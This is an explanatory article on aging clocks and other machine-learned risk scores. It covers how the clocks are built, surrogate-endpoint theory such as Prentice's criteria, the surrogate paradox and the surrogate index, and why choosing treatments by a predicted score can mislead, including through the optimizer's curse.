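# Aging Clocks and Other Machine-Learned Scores as Treatment Targets

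## What it means to treat a predictor as a target

An aging clock is a model that takes measurements of a person's body and returns a biological age, which is meant to describe their health better than the years since birth do. Researchers have fitted such models to data from blood, tissue, scans and photographs. Clocks belong to a wider family of machine-learned scores that predict disease or death. Many researchers and doctors also want to choose treatments because they improve the score, which accurate prediction alone does not justify.

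Suppose a model that estimates age from photographs of faces puts a grey-haired man of sixty at sixty-two. He dyes his hair brown, and the model puts him at fifty-six in a new photograph, though his arteries have not changed. *Explainability Requires Interactivity* (Kirchler, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that editing portraits to grey the hair made an age model return a considerably higher age. The evidence is only a few example images, and the edits greyed hair rather than darkening it, so the lower estimate after dyeing is an inference. Human judges also rely on hair colour. In *Why Some Women Look Young for Their Age*, Danish twins with greyer hair looked older for their age in passport-type photographs, but the link disappeared when the researchers removed the hair from the pictures.

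The face model can still be useful. The review *Functional, molecular, and digital measurements of biological age* describes FaceAge, a neural network trained on 58,851 healthy people and then tested in 4,906 patients with cancer, where the gap between face age and real age helped to predict how patients would fare. Grey hair is also a good clue to age, as long as people aren't dyeing it to lower their estimated age. If a drug or diet lowers a score, the score alone can't show whether the treatment altered whatever made the score predictive or only changed the score, as hair dye would.

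### How a clock is built

Most clocks start from DNA methylation, the attachment of chemical tags called methyl groups to DNA. In these data the tags sit at CpG sites, where the DNA letter C comes directly before a G. At many sites, the share of cells carrying the tag rises or falls with age. In *Genome-wide Methylation Profiles Reveal Quantitative Views of Human Aging Rates* (2013), Hannum, Guinney and colleagues measured 485,577 sites in the blood of 656 people aged 19 to 101. Each measurement is the approximate fraction of the sampled DNA that carries the tag at that site, from 0 to 1. Methylation changed with age at about 15% of the sites.

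The next step turns the fractions into an age. Multiply each site's fraction by a weight, add everything up, and add a constant. A crude version needs very little: *Turning back time* recounts how Bocklandt and colleagues, in 2011, predicted age from saliva with an average error of 3.5 years using three sites. With hundreds of thousands of sites and a few hundred people, though, ordinary regression breaks down. Infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and most of them would fail on the next person. Clock builders therefore add a penalty for large weights. The usual method, the elastic net, looks for the weights *b* that minimize

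(1/2n) Σᵢ (F(ageᵢ) − b₀ − Σⱼ bⱼxᵢⱼ)² + λ [ α Σⱼ |bⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σⱼ bⱼ² ]

Here *n* is the number of samples, *xᵢⱼ* is the methylation fraction of sample *i* at site *j*, and F is a fixed transformation of age. The left-hand part is the prediction error. In the bracket, the sum of absolute values selects sites by pushing most weights to exactly zero, and the sum of squares keeps that selection stable when methylation at many sites is correlated. λ sets the strength of the penalty, and α sets the balance between its two sums.

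*DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types* (Horvath, 2013) applied this procedure to 21,369 methylation sites in data sets covering 51 healthy tissues and cell types. With α set to 0.5, the procedure kept 353 sites. Horvath's F accounts for methylation changing quickly in childhood and at a steady rate in adulthood, and inverting F converts the result to an age in years. In samples not used for fitting, half of the predictions were within 3.6 years of the true age. Predictions were much less accurate in some tissues, with a median error of 12 years in heart and 18 in skeletal muscle.

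The elastic net chose the 353 sites for how well they predict age in combination, so their weights are not a list of what causes aging. *Hierarchy and control of ageing-related methylation networks* points out that most of these sites are only weakly related to age individually, and that the strongest single sites, near a gene called ELOVL2, are not in the clock. Kriukov, Efimov and colleagues (2025), in *Do we actually need aging clocks?*, warn against treating contributions to a clock's prediction as causal effects. The weights determine how much changing the methylation of one site would shift the score, but the regression contains no information about what that change would do to the body.

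The last step compares the predicted age with the real one. Simple subtraction works, but many researchers use a regression residual instead. If a clock gives sixty-year-olds 62 on average, a sixty-year-old with a reading of 66 has a residual of 4, whereas subtraction would give 6. Researchers call this gap "age acceleration". In *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions*, Moqri, Herzog and colleagues (2023) prefer "age deviation", partly because a gap measured on one day doesn't show how fast someone is aging.

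### What a clock is trained to predict

The same method can predict quantities other than age, and the choice of quantity affects what the score is useful for. Horvath and Hannum and colleagues both used chronological age. A clock that predicted chronological age perfectly would give every sixty-year-old the same reading, and so would be useless for judging health. Kriukov and colleagues call this the biomarker paradox. The medical interest is therefore in the clock's errors, some of which do relate to mortality. But the signal can be missing where one would most expect it. Horvath found no age acceleration in cells from people with progeria, a group of diseases that resemble premature aging, though his sample was small.

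Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan*, trained a clock to predict a measure of mortality risk instead of age. They first modelled the risk of death from 42 clinical markers and age in 9,926 American adults with more than 23 years of follow-up. They selected nine of the markers, including blood sugar, albumin and white cell count, and expressed the combined risk in years. They then fitted a second model to predict that number from DNA methylation in a separate group of 456 Italians. The resulting score, PhenoAge, uses 513 methylation sites. Among people of the same chronological age, each extra year of PhenoAge was associated with a 4.5% higher risk of death.

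In *DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, Lu, Quach and colleagues (2019) used DNA methylation to estimate the levels of 88 proteins in blood plasma and the amount a person had smoked. Twelve of the protein estimates matched the measured levels well enough to keep. They then fitted a model of time to death using these twelve, the smoking estimate, age and sex, and the procedure retained seven of the proteins and smoking. They rescaled the resulting risk so that its average and spread matched those of real ages, which makes the "years" in GrimAge a choice of unit. They write that GrimAge technically estimates mortality risk, and that it estimates biological age only "metaphorically speaking".

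DunedinPACE estimates how fast a person is aging. *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (Belsky, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) draws on a study of 1,037 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–1973. Because everyone was the same age, differences between generations could not be mistaken for aging. The researchers tracked 19 markers of heart, kidney, lung, gum and other organ health at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45, estimated how fast each marker was worsening in each person, and added up the slopes. On a scale where the average person ages one biological year per calendar year, the slowest participant scored 0.40 and the fastest 2.44. They then used an elastic net to select 173 methylation sites that can be measured in a single blood sample to approximate this twenty-year record.

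Researchers often call clocks fitted to age first-generation, clocks fitted to mortality or clinical risk second-generation, and DunedinPACE third-generation. The later generations predict death better, as *Longitudinal changes in epigenetic clocks predict survival in the InCHIANTI cohort* found in an Italian population study. That comparison probably overstates PhenoAge's performance a little, because Levine and colleagues had fitted its methylation weights in the same cohort.

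Protein clocks use protein levels in the blood as inputs, and gene-expression clocks use the amounts of RNA that cells copy from their genes. The model can also be nonlinear. *Modeling transcriptomic age using knowledge-primed artificial neural networks* describes a neural network that estimates age from gene activity in skin.

Aging clocks cannot be checked against an independent measure of biological age, because the only way to measure it is to run a clock. So, as Kriukov and colleagues put it, every new clock in effect defines its own biological age. A treatment that lowers PhenoAge by two years and one that lowers GrimAge by two years have not necessarily had the same effect.

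### Why people want a fast score

A drug that slowed human aging would reduce illness and deaths, but mostly long after the first dose. Researchers can follow short-lived animals until they die, but Belsky and colleagues write that human lifespans make such trials prohibitively slow in people. By comparison, a blood test before and after a few months of treatment is quick. In 2013, Horvath suggested that his clock might become a surrogate marker for rejuvenation therapies, though his paper left open whether methylation age only marks aging or also helps drive it. By 2020, *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans*, which introduced the forerunner of DunedinPACE, stated that trials need such measures as surrogate endpoints.

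Kriukov and colleagues object that estimating an age is an unnecessary step in predicting who will fall ill. A model can predict illness directly, and reducing everything to one age may discard information. This is a strong argument when the goal is forecasting.

Training a model to predict illness directly does not justify using its score as a treatment target, because even a model fitted to death records learns from people whom nobody was treating in order to lower its output.

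### The terms that keep the claims apart

Clinical outcomes are the things patients care about directly, such as death, a stroke, a broken hip or the loss of the ability to live alone. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that replaces a clinical outcome in a trial because researchers expect a change in it to predict a change in the outcome. For example, a trial of a drug meant to prevent strokes might measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

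A score has prognostic value if it separates people who will fare worse from people who will fare better when nobody intervenes on it. The 4.5% figure indicates that PhenoAge has prognostic value. A score is responsive if it changes after a treatment, as the face model's does after hair dye. Clocks can also respond to medicines. *Semaglutide slows epigenetic aging in a randomized trial of HIV-associated lipohypertrophy* reports one case, involving a drug best known for treating diabetes and obesity. Clocks fitted to chronological age tend to respond less. *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* offers a plausible reason: fitting to age favors sites that track age regardless of what a person eats or takes.

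A score has causal validity when a treatment's effect on the score correctly indicates its effect on the outcome. Suppose a trial helps half of its smokers to quit, and their GrimAge and death rate fall by matching amounts. GrimAge would then have causal validity for quitting smoking, but not necessarily for a pill, because causal validity depends on the treatment and the outcome as well as the score. Without it, a treatment may change the score and leave the outcome unchanged, as hair dye does with gray hair. A treatment could also improve the score and make the patient worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. *Why Epigenetic Clocks May Fail to Measure Anti-Aging Effects* raises one way this could happen, which is that some methylation changes in old age are repairs and a drug switches them off.

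Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. DunedinPACE was trained on data from people between 26 and 45, so its predictions may not hold fully for people aged 80. A treatment can also cause a shift. For example, grey hair and wrinkles usually appear together in ordinary photographs, but hair dye hides the grey and leaves the wrinkles.

### Four uses, with rising demands

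Forecasting who is at risk is the least demanding use of a predictor. Moqri and colleagues list PhenoAge and GrimAge as licensed for use in life insurance, and an insurer needs only the scores' association with mortality to hold among its customers, whatever the reason for it. A doctor can also use a forecast to find patients who need attention, provided that the treatment they then get has been shown to improve outcomes.

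Interpreting a trial's results requires a causal claim. *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise* applied aging clocks to older adults in the DO-HEALTH trial. Random assignment can show that a treatment changed the clock score. Concluding that the treatment also improved health requires the further claim that, for this treatment in these people, the effect on the score goes along with an effect on the health outcome. Knowledge of how the treatment works can support or weaken this narrow claim.

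Screening candidate treatments with an aging clock requires a broader claim than testing one treatment does. A laboratory that ranks a thousand compounds by how far they lower a clock needs lower scores to go with better health across compounds that work in different ways, including ones whose workings nobody understands, and reliably enough for the ranking to be useful. A compound that lowers the clock without slowing aging, much as hair dye covers grey hair, may rank first.

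Adjusting one person's treatment is the most demanding use. A doctor who changes the drug or the dose until the patient's clock falls is assuming that the patient's risk falls with it. Evidence about averages cannot guarantee that, since a drug might lower everybody's score while helping some people and harming others. The measurement must also be repeatable enough to distinguish a real change from measurement error. When laboratories measured the same blood samples twice with DunedinPACE, Belsky and colleagues found an intraclass correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. But a clock can be this repeatable and still be a poor guide to treatment. Consumers are already close to using clocks this way. Moqri and colleagues list GlycanAge, a clock based on sugar molecules attached to antibodies, as a commercial test for tracking a person's response to lifestyle changes.

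## Why an accurate predictor can misjudge a treatment

People with high clock readings die earlier, on average, than people of the same age with low ones. Several causal arrangements can produce this correlation. Lowering the reading would save lives under some of them and cause deaths under others, yet the clock could predict equally well in every case. Making a clock more accurate therefore doesn't settle whether researchers can use it to judge a treatment.

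In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, although releasing more storks would not raise the birth rate. They write that a statistical model is accurate only while conditions stay the same, and an intervention changes the conditions.

### Causal structures behind the same correlation

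A score is most useful when it measures a cause of the outcome, as GrimAge partly does with smoking. When a smoker quits, both the score and the risk can fall. But a drug that reset the smoking-related methylation sites in someone who kept smoking would lower GrimAge, probably without protecting the lungs.

A score and an outcome can also be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose polluted air damages the heart and, separately, alters methylation at a site that a clock uses. The clock will then give higher readings in people at higher risk of a heart attack. Cleaner air would lower both the reading and the risk, but a drug that reversed the methylation change would lower only the reading.

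Some scores measure a consequence of disease. An undetected tumor may release a protein into the blood, and a protein clock that measures that protein will give high readings to people who soon die. Removing the tumor lowers the reading and the risk of death, while filtering the protein out of the blood lowers only the reading.

Lowering a score can do harm when part of it measures a protective response. White cell count is one of the nine clinical markers behind PhenoAge, and a high count raises the estimated risk. The count also rises when the body fights an infection. Suppressing white cells in a patient with pneumonia would improve that part of the score but weaken the patient's defenses.

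A treatment can also affect the outcome in ways that the score does not capture. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*, a paper on cancer trials, considers a drug with lethal side effects. If the toxicity is unrelated to the marker, larger improvements in the marker can still accompany larger gains in survival. But if the toxicity increases with the benefit, as it might at higher doses, improving the marker may not extend life.

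A clock built from hundreds of methylation sites probably mixes several of these structures. Genetic studies can help distinguish the sites that affect mortality from those that are only correlated with it, which can't be done from the correlation alone.

### A drug that lowers the clock and raises the death rate

Suppose that, among people of the same age, a clock reading one year lower is associated with a 5% lower death rate (close to the figure for PhenoAge), and that a drug lowers the reading by two years. If the same relationship held for reductions caused by the drug, the death rate of treated people would be 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, times that of untreated people. This ratio of death rates is called a hazard ratio.

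Suppose the drug changes only inputs that have no effect on mortality, and has a side effect that raises mortality by 8%, so the true hazard ratio is 1.08. If 100 people would have died without the drug, about 108 would die with it, although the clock result implies about 90.

The drug might also do some good. Let *f* be the share of the two-year drop that lowers mortality as much as the correlation suggests. The hazard ratio is then

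0.95^(2*f*) × 1.08

With *f* at 1, this comes to 0.97, a real benefit but a much smaller one than the clock implied. The clock shows the same two-year drop whatever *f* is, but the drug has no net effect on deaths when *f* is about 0.75. If more than about a quarter of the drop reflects no real benefit, the drug kills more people than it saves.

### Prentice's criteria

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed that a marker should be called a surrogate only if a test of whether treatments differ in their effect on the marker is also a valid test of whether they differ in their effect on the outcome. Other writers had mainly required a close relationship between the marker and the outcome.

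He turned this into conditions that researchers could in principle check. Write λ(t) for the death rate at time *t*, S(t) for the history of the surrogate up to that time, and *x* for the treatment. The conditions are

λ(t | S(t), x) = λ(t | S(t))

λ(t | S(t)) ≠ λ(t)

The equation means that patients with the same surrogate history have the same death rate, whichever treatment they received. The inequality means that the surrogate is related to risk, which is true of any score with prognostic value. Prentice also had to exclude treatments whose effects on the surrogate cancel out exactly in the average risk.

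The equation does not hold for the imaginary drug. If a treated person's clock reads 60, it would have read 62 without the drug. That person still has the risk that goes with 62, which is 1/0.95², or 1.11, times the risk at 60. The side effect multiplies this by 1.08. So among people whose clocks read 60, the treated die at about 1.20 times the rate of the untreated.

Prentice's definition applies to a particular set of treatments. He wrote that a series of blood pressure readings might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare blood pressure drugs, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events*, which sets out a common four-part version of the criteria, notes that a marker may meet them for one intervention but not for another.

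Checking the equation is hard, mostly because it takes the data that a surrogate is supposed to make unnecessary. Researchers need a trial that recorded treatment, surrogate and outcome in the same people, with enough deaths to compare treated and untreated people at each level of the surrogate. They also have to show that a difference is zero, and a small trial will often find no clear difference even when one exists.

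Hoefen, Flanders and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation with Causal Mediation*, encountered this in a trial of solanezumab, an antibody against the amyloid protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. They estimated how much of the drug's effect on cognition passed through amyloid in the brain. The estimates were close to zero, as expected for a drug that hadn't shown a benefit. But the width of the confidence intervals varied by up to a factor of 17 across reasonable choices of measurements and adjustments.

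Comparing people with the same surrogate value also gives up some of the protection of randomization. Random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups alike at the start, but treated and untreated people who both score 60 may differ in other ways, because the treatment helped determine who scores 60. *Bayesian meta-analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* makes the related criticism that the model behind Prentice's criteria leaves out common causes of the surrogate and the outcome, so satisfying the criteria doesn't guarantee a causal link between the treatment's effects on the two.

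The equation's requirements can conflict even for a sensible marker. Prentice considered judging mammography programs by diagnoses of advanced breast cancer instead of deaths. The equation would require a definition of "advanced" broad enough that women without the diagnosis rarely die of breast cancer, but narrow enough that women with the diagnosis face the same risk of dying of the disease whether or not they attended screening, and there may be no cutoff that meets both requirements.

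Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about surrogates that meet his strict definition. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for planning trials, still describes his criteria as conceptually important but of limited practical use.

### The surrogate paradox

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007) named the surrogate paradox in *Criteria for surrogate end points*. They defined it as a case where a treatment has a positive effect on the surrogate and the surrogate has a positive effect on the outcome, but the treatment has a negative effect on the outcome. This can happen even if the treatment has no side effects.

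They illustrated it with invented numbers for a drug that corrects irregular heart rhythms, a type of drug with a troubled history. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) reproduces the numbers. In the example, each patient belongs to one of two groups that nobody can tell apart, and the drug affects survival only through its effect on heart rhythm.

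| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients | 30% | 70% |
| Regular rhythm without the drug | 98% | 2% |
| Regular rhythm with the drug | 79% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is regular | 98% | 99% |
| Survival if the rhythm is irregular | 0% | 98% |

Across all patients, the drug lowers survival from 97.4% to 92.5%, even though it raises the share with a regular rhythm by 62 percentage points. It corrects the rhythm in group B, where rhythm hardly affects survival, and disturbs it in group A, where survival depends on it. Giving everyone a regular rhythm instead of an irregular one would raise survival by 30 points. If there were no hidden groups, multiplying the two effects would correctly predict that the drug raises survival by about 19 points. In a randomized trial that measured only rhythm, the drug would look highly successful.

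The same could happen with a clock. A drug might greatly lower readings in people whose readings have little to do with their risk, and slightly raise them in people whose readings do reflect their risk. The average reading could still fall by two years.

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested three questions for judging the danger, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* presents as a checklist:

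- Might the treatment harm the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate?
- Might confounding explain the association between surrogate and outcome?
- Might the treatment change the surrogate in different people from those in whom the surrogate affects the outcome?

Someone who can answer "probably not" to all of these questions has more reason to trust the surrogate, though the answers are judgments. For many clocks, it is hard to see how anyone could give those answers about a new drug, since they depend on what the drug does and why each input predicts death.

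There are also formal conditions that exclude the paradox. *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives a set of them. Let S and Y be the surrogate and the outcome, with higher values better for both, and let the superscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without treatment (*a* stands for either):

- P(Yᵃ > y | Sᵃ = s) increases with s. People with better surrogate values tend to have better outcomes.
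- P(S¹ > s) ≥ P(S⁰ > s) for every s. The treatment shifts the whole distribution of the surrogate upward, and not just its average.
- P(Y¹ > y | S¹ = s) ≥ P(Y⁰ > y | S⁰ = s) for every s. At any given surrogate value, treated people do at least as well as untreated people.

The condition about people with equal surrogate values is weaker than Prentice's equation because it allows extra benefit from the treatment and rules out only extra harm. The rhythm drug violates it badly. Among patients with an irregular rhythm, 97% of the untreated survive, because nearly all of them are in group B, but only 10% of the treated survive, because most of them are in group A. Finding this out requires data on outcomes in treated patients. A trial that measures only the surrogate can check only the condition about the surrogate's distribution.

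Yin and colleagues looked for a test that could rule out the paradox without outcomes from patients on the new treatment. They showed that, for a yes-or-no surrogate that carries the treatment's whole effect, the surrogate's effect on the outcome has to exceed a threshold, not just be positive. Researchers can calculate this threshold from the outcomes of untreated patients and the surrogate values of treated ones. With the rhythm figures, the threshold is 0.37 and the effect is 0.30, so the test correctly doesn't rule out the paradox.

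Applying this to a clock would require knowing the causal effect of the clock reading on death. Nobody has measured that effect, and it may not be a single number, because quitting smoking and resetting a methylation site could lower the reading by the same amount but have very different effects on the risk of death.

### The surrogate index

Using more markers can help, since a treatment that bypasses one of them may show up in another. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, built a method on this idea. It uses two sets of data. An experiment records the treatment and some short-term measurements but ends before the outcome arrives. A separate observational data set records the same measurements and the outcome, but not the treatment. Researchers fit a model to the observational data that predicts the outcome from the measurements:

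μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Here *s* stands for the short-term measurements and *x* for people's traits before treatment. The researchers calculate the prediction, called the surrogate index, for everyone in the experiment. They estimate the treatment's effect on the outcome as the difference between the average index in the treated and control groups.

A mortality clock such as GrimAge has much the same form, and a trial can compare its average in treated and control groups in the same way. When GrimAge stands in for mortality, it therefore needs roughly the assumptions that Athey and colleagues set out:

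- *Unconfoundedness.* Nothing unmeasured influences both who gets the treatment and how they fare. Random assignment takes care of this.
- *Surrogacy.* Among people with the same measurements and prior traits, the treatment tells nothing more about the outcome. This is Prentice's condition, applied to the whole set of measurements.
- *Comparability.* The measurements predict the outcome in the same way in the experiment as in the observational data.

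If all the assumptions hold, the effect on the index equals the effect on the outcome. If only unconfoundedness holds, the method still gives a valid estimate of the effect on the index, which for a clock is its responsiveness to the treatment.

With the data split like this, no one can test the assumptions, because neither data set contains both the treatment and the outcome. Athey and colleagues use an example from advertising to show how the assumptions might fail. Clicks on informative advertisements predict purchases, but a misleading "click-bait" advertisement gets many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so an index that relies on clicks will overrate it. Adding the time people spend on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error.

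The method did well when Athey and colleagues checked it against a known long-term result. In the 1980s, a randomized trial in Riverside, California, tested a job-training program for people on welfare. The program raised average employment by 6.4 percentage points over nine years. The researchers set the long-term results aside and predicted them from early employment, earnings and welfare payments, using a model fitted to three other Californian sites. With five quarters of data, the estimates came within two standard errors of the real effect. Averaging the early results took more than 25 quarters to get that close.

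This is good evidence that a surrogate index can work, but the case was favorable because the short-term measurements included early values of the outcome itself and the other sites ran related programs. When the outcome is death, an aging clock can't include early values of it.

The index can give a more precise estimate than the outcome would. With six quarters of data, the standard error for employment was 35% smaller than in the full nine-year comparison. *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials* discusses a similar calculation for breast cancer, in which predictors of death gave nearly three times as much statistical information about a treatment's effect on mortality as the deaths themselves. The paper presents the mathematics as correct and Prentice's criterion as the problem. Athey and colleagues explain that the precision comes from assuming surrogacy, which implies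 that any variation in the outcome that the surrogates don't predict is unrelated to the treatment. The analyst can then discard that variation as noise. If surrogacy is false, the analyst also discards the effects of an unmeasured side effect, which makes the precise estimate wrong.

Adding more measurements also does little to correct for hidden common causes. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that surrogacy can fail even when the treatment affects the outcome only through the short-term measurements, if something unmeasured influences both the measurements and the outcome. The resulting estimates are too large and may have the wrong sign. For example, a change to an online service could raise engagement this month but drive users away over the year. For a clock, the hidden influence might be childhood poverty,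 which could plausibly affect both methylation and survival.

*Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) relaxes the surrogacy and comparability assumptions by learning from many past experiments how average short-term effects relate to average long-term ones. But the method needs at least as many experiments as there are short-term measurements, and typically far more.

### Predicting people and predicting effects

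A predictor can also fail by missing a benefit that is really there. Reich (2026), in *Prediction decomposition for causal analysis*, shows how this happens by splitting an outcome into parts. For person *i* at time *t*,

outcome = α + μᵢ + γ·Treatᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here α is the average, μᵢ is the person's lasting difference from it, γ is the true effect of the treatment, and εᵢₜ is the person's ordinary fluctuation over time. A model trained on untreated people may pick up each part to a different degree:

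prediction = α + η_μ·μᵢ + η_T·γ·Treatᵢₜ + η_ε·εᵢₜ + νᵢₜ

Each η is 1 if the model captures that part fully and 0 if it misses it, and ν is random error. In a randomized trial, comparing the average predictions for the treated and control groups gives η_T × γ, so η_T alone determines how much of the true effect the researchers will see.

Accuracy depends mostly on other things. In Reich's simulations, the lasting differences between people have a standard deviation of 1,400, the fluctuations within a person have one of 600, and the true effect is 200. Consider a model that knows everyone's fixed traits perfectly and nothing else. Its R-squared, the share of the variation in outcomes that it accounts for, is

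1,400² / (1,400² + 600²) ≈ 0.84

A model that predicts from fixed traits alone looks excellent, but it will put the treatment's effect at zero, because a treatment doesn't change fixed traits. A model that ignored fixed traits and captured everything else would have an R-squared of only about 0.16, but would recover the full effect of 200. In Reich's example, a model that predicts how much people consume from their phone records may learn to recognize who lives in a wealthy area, but a cash grant doesn't change where people live. A clock that relied on lasting traces of a person's childhood would have the same problem.

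Measuring η_T requires an experiment that records the real outcome, which researchers are usually trying to avoid. Reich suggests estimating η_ε instead. Researchers would measure the outcome and the prediction twice in untreated people, then regress the change in the prediction on the change in the outcome. The slope estimates η_ε. A model that tracks natural changes within a person seems more likely to detect a treatment's effect than one that only distinguishes between people, though Reich calls this a conjecture and tests it only on simulated data. If η_T and η_ε are equal, dividing the measured effect on the prediction by η_ε gives the true effect on the outcome.

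Clocks have a practical limit because researchers cannot measure death twice in the same person. They could estimate η_ε for grip strength or walking speed instead, but they would then have to assume that the result carries over to survival.

Reich's equation also leaves out the failure that matters most for a drug chosen by its effect on a clock. If the treatment has no effect on the outcome, γ is zero, and so is η_T × γ. The score can't move in this model unless the outcome does. Allowing for an empty change takes another term, which is an extension of Reich's model and not part of it:

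prediction = α + η_μ·μᵢ + (η_T·γ + δ)·Treatᵢₜ + η_ε·εᵢₜ + νᵢₜ

The new term δ is the part of the score's change that corresponds to no change in the outcome. The measured effect becomes η_T·γ + δ. For hair dye and the face model, γ is zero and δ is the entire drop in estimated age. For the imaginary drug, in log hazard ratios, which add, γ is +0.08, η_T is zero because the side effect doesn't change the clock's score, and δ is −0.10.

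A trial that measures only the score can't separate δ from η_T·γ. Data from untreated people can't separate them either, because δ exists only in people who have taken the treatment. Reich's correction can even enlarge the error. If η_ε is 0.5, dividing by it turns a two-year improvement in the score that reflects no real benefit into a four-year one.

### Choosing between treatments

Even a perfect forecast may be a poor basis for deciding what to do. In *On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction*, Liu, Barocas and colleagues (2023) study a decision maker who knows how every cause leads to the outcome and only has to decide what to measure in each person before acting. Their simplest model has two hidden conditions, and the outcome is good only if both conditions are good.

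Suppose there are 1,600 patients, each of whom is well only if organs A and B both work. Each organ fails in a quarter of patients, independently of the other, so 900 patients are well, 300 have only A failing, 300 have only B failing, and 100 have both failing. A doctor can repair one organ per patient and can use only one kind of test. Each repair counts as a loss of 0.3 of a recovery.

| What the test shows | Best use of it | Patients treated | Recoveries | Recoveries minus cost |
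|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is unwell, with perfect accuracy | Repair B in all of them | 700 | 300 | 90 |
| Whether A has failed | Repair A where it has | 400 | 300 | 180 |
| Whether B alone has failed | Repair B where it has | 300 | 300 | 210 |

The perfect forecast has less than half the value of the best test because it identifies which patients need help but not which help they need. If the burden of a repair were greater than about 0.43 of a recovery, the forecast would have no value.

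Liu and colleagues prove a general version for outcomes and conditions that are either good or bad. A prediction of the outcome is the best single measurement only if one action is enough to produce a good outcome whatever is wrong with the person. Otherwise, some other measurement leads to better decisions, as long as the benefit of a good outcome outweighs the burden of acting. The model is simple, but it favors prediction by assuming perfect forecasts and complete knowledge of causes, which real doctors don't have.

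An aging clock reduces hundreds of measurements to one number. Two people whose readings are both five years above their actual age may need different treatments, and the number can't show which one each person needs. This would matter less if a single drug helped everyone with a high reading.

Doctors already use forecasts in a way that avoids much of this trouble. QRISK, a model used in Britain, estimates a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years, and national guidelines recommend considering a statin when that risk exceeds 10%. Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020), in *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, note that such a model can't indicate which treatment would lower a given person's risk the most. They searched about 5,000 papers for ways to predict a person's risk under different treatments and found 13 that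 qualified. One approach is to combine the forecast with treatment effects from clinical trials. If someone's risk is 20%, and trials that counted heart attacks and strokes found that a drug prevents a quarter of them, the risk with the drug should be about 15%. This estimate assumes that the trial result applies to the patient, but it doesn't require the drug to change the score.

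## What happens when many options are searched for the best score

The imaginary drug that lowered the clock and raised the death rate was a single drug, chosen without regard to its clock result. Choosing by the score adds another problem. When a laboratory tests 1,000 compounds and takes the top scorer forward, that compound may have scored highest because it works well or because its score contains a large error in its favor. The largest such error tends to grow with the number of compounds tested.

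An unbiased score is right on average for one treatment planned in advance. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when people choose the option with the highest estimate, that option is worse than its estimate on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. If several treatments have no effect and each is measured with an error that has a standard deviation of 1, the highest reading averages 0.85 for three treatments and 3.24 for 1,000.

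### How much of the winning score is real

Let T be a treatment's true effect and ε the error in its score, so that the observed effect is O = T + ε. All three are in the same units, and larger is better. Suppose T and ε are independent and normally distributed with mean zero, and have variances τ² and σ². Now subtract a fraction *k* of the observed effect from the true one, choosing *k* so that the remainder is uncorrelated with O:

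Cov(T − *k*O, O) = τ² − *k*(τ² + σ²) = 0

*k* = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For normal variables like these, no correlation means independence, so the remainder averages zero whatever O turns out to be. The expected true effect is therefore

E[T | O] = O × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The expected true effect is the observed effect multiplied by the share of the total variance that comes from differences in true effects. Choosing the option with the highest score doesn't change this formula, because the choice depends only on the observed effects.

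Suppose true effects have a standard deviation of 1 and errors have one of 3. The total variance is 1 + 9 = 10, so observed effects have a standard deviation of about 3.16. The best of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 3.16, or 10, on average, and its expected true effect is a tenth of that, or about 1. A treatment chosen in advance that scored 10 would have the same expected true effect, but only about one in 1,300 such treatments would score that high, whereas the search selects the highest score.

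The search does better than picking a compound at random, which would give an expected effect of zero. But the best compound on the list has a true effect of about 3.2, and the winner's expected true effect is only a third of that. Anyone who believes the winning score will expect ten times the effect they should. Searching more candidates widens the gap between the winner's score and its true effect. With a million candidates, the winner scores about 15 and its expected true effect is about 1.5. Large searches are realistic, since an AI search involving clocks has already run through 43,529 comparisons.

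The curse causes less disappointment when the options' true values are further apart, as Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their simulation results confirms. In the formula, raising the standard deviation of the true values to 3 makes half of the winning score real.

According to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), Smith and Winkler used hierarchical Bayesian analysis, as did a paper the blogger co-wrote a year later. The method treats the options as members of a group and pulls each estimate toward the group's average. This corrects the expected value of the top-scoring option, but doesn't change the ranking if every score is equally unreliable. The method also requires an estimate of the error variance. For an aging clock, the error includes the gap between the clock and health, which can't be estimated from clock readings alone.

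### Noise, model error and unfamiliar candidates

Repeated measurement reduces the random part of the error. If all the error in the example were random, averaging nine readings per compound would cut its standard deviation from 3 to 1. The winner would then score about 4.6, and half of that would be real.

Other errors come from the model and recur in every reading. An example is δ from the last section, the part of a score's change that matches no change in the outcome. A search favors the compounds with the largest δ. If all the error in the example were of this kind, the winner would still have a score of 10 and an expected true effect of 1 after nine readings or nine hundred.

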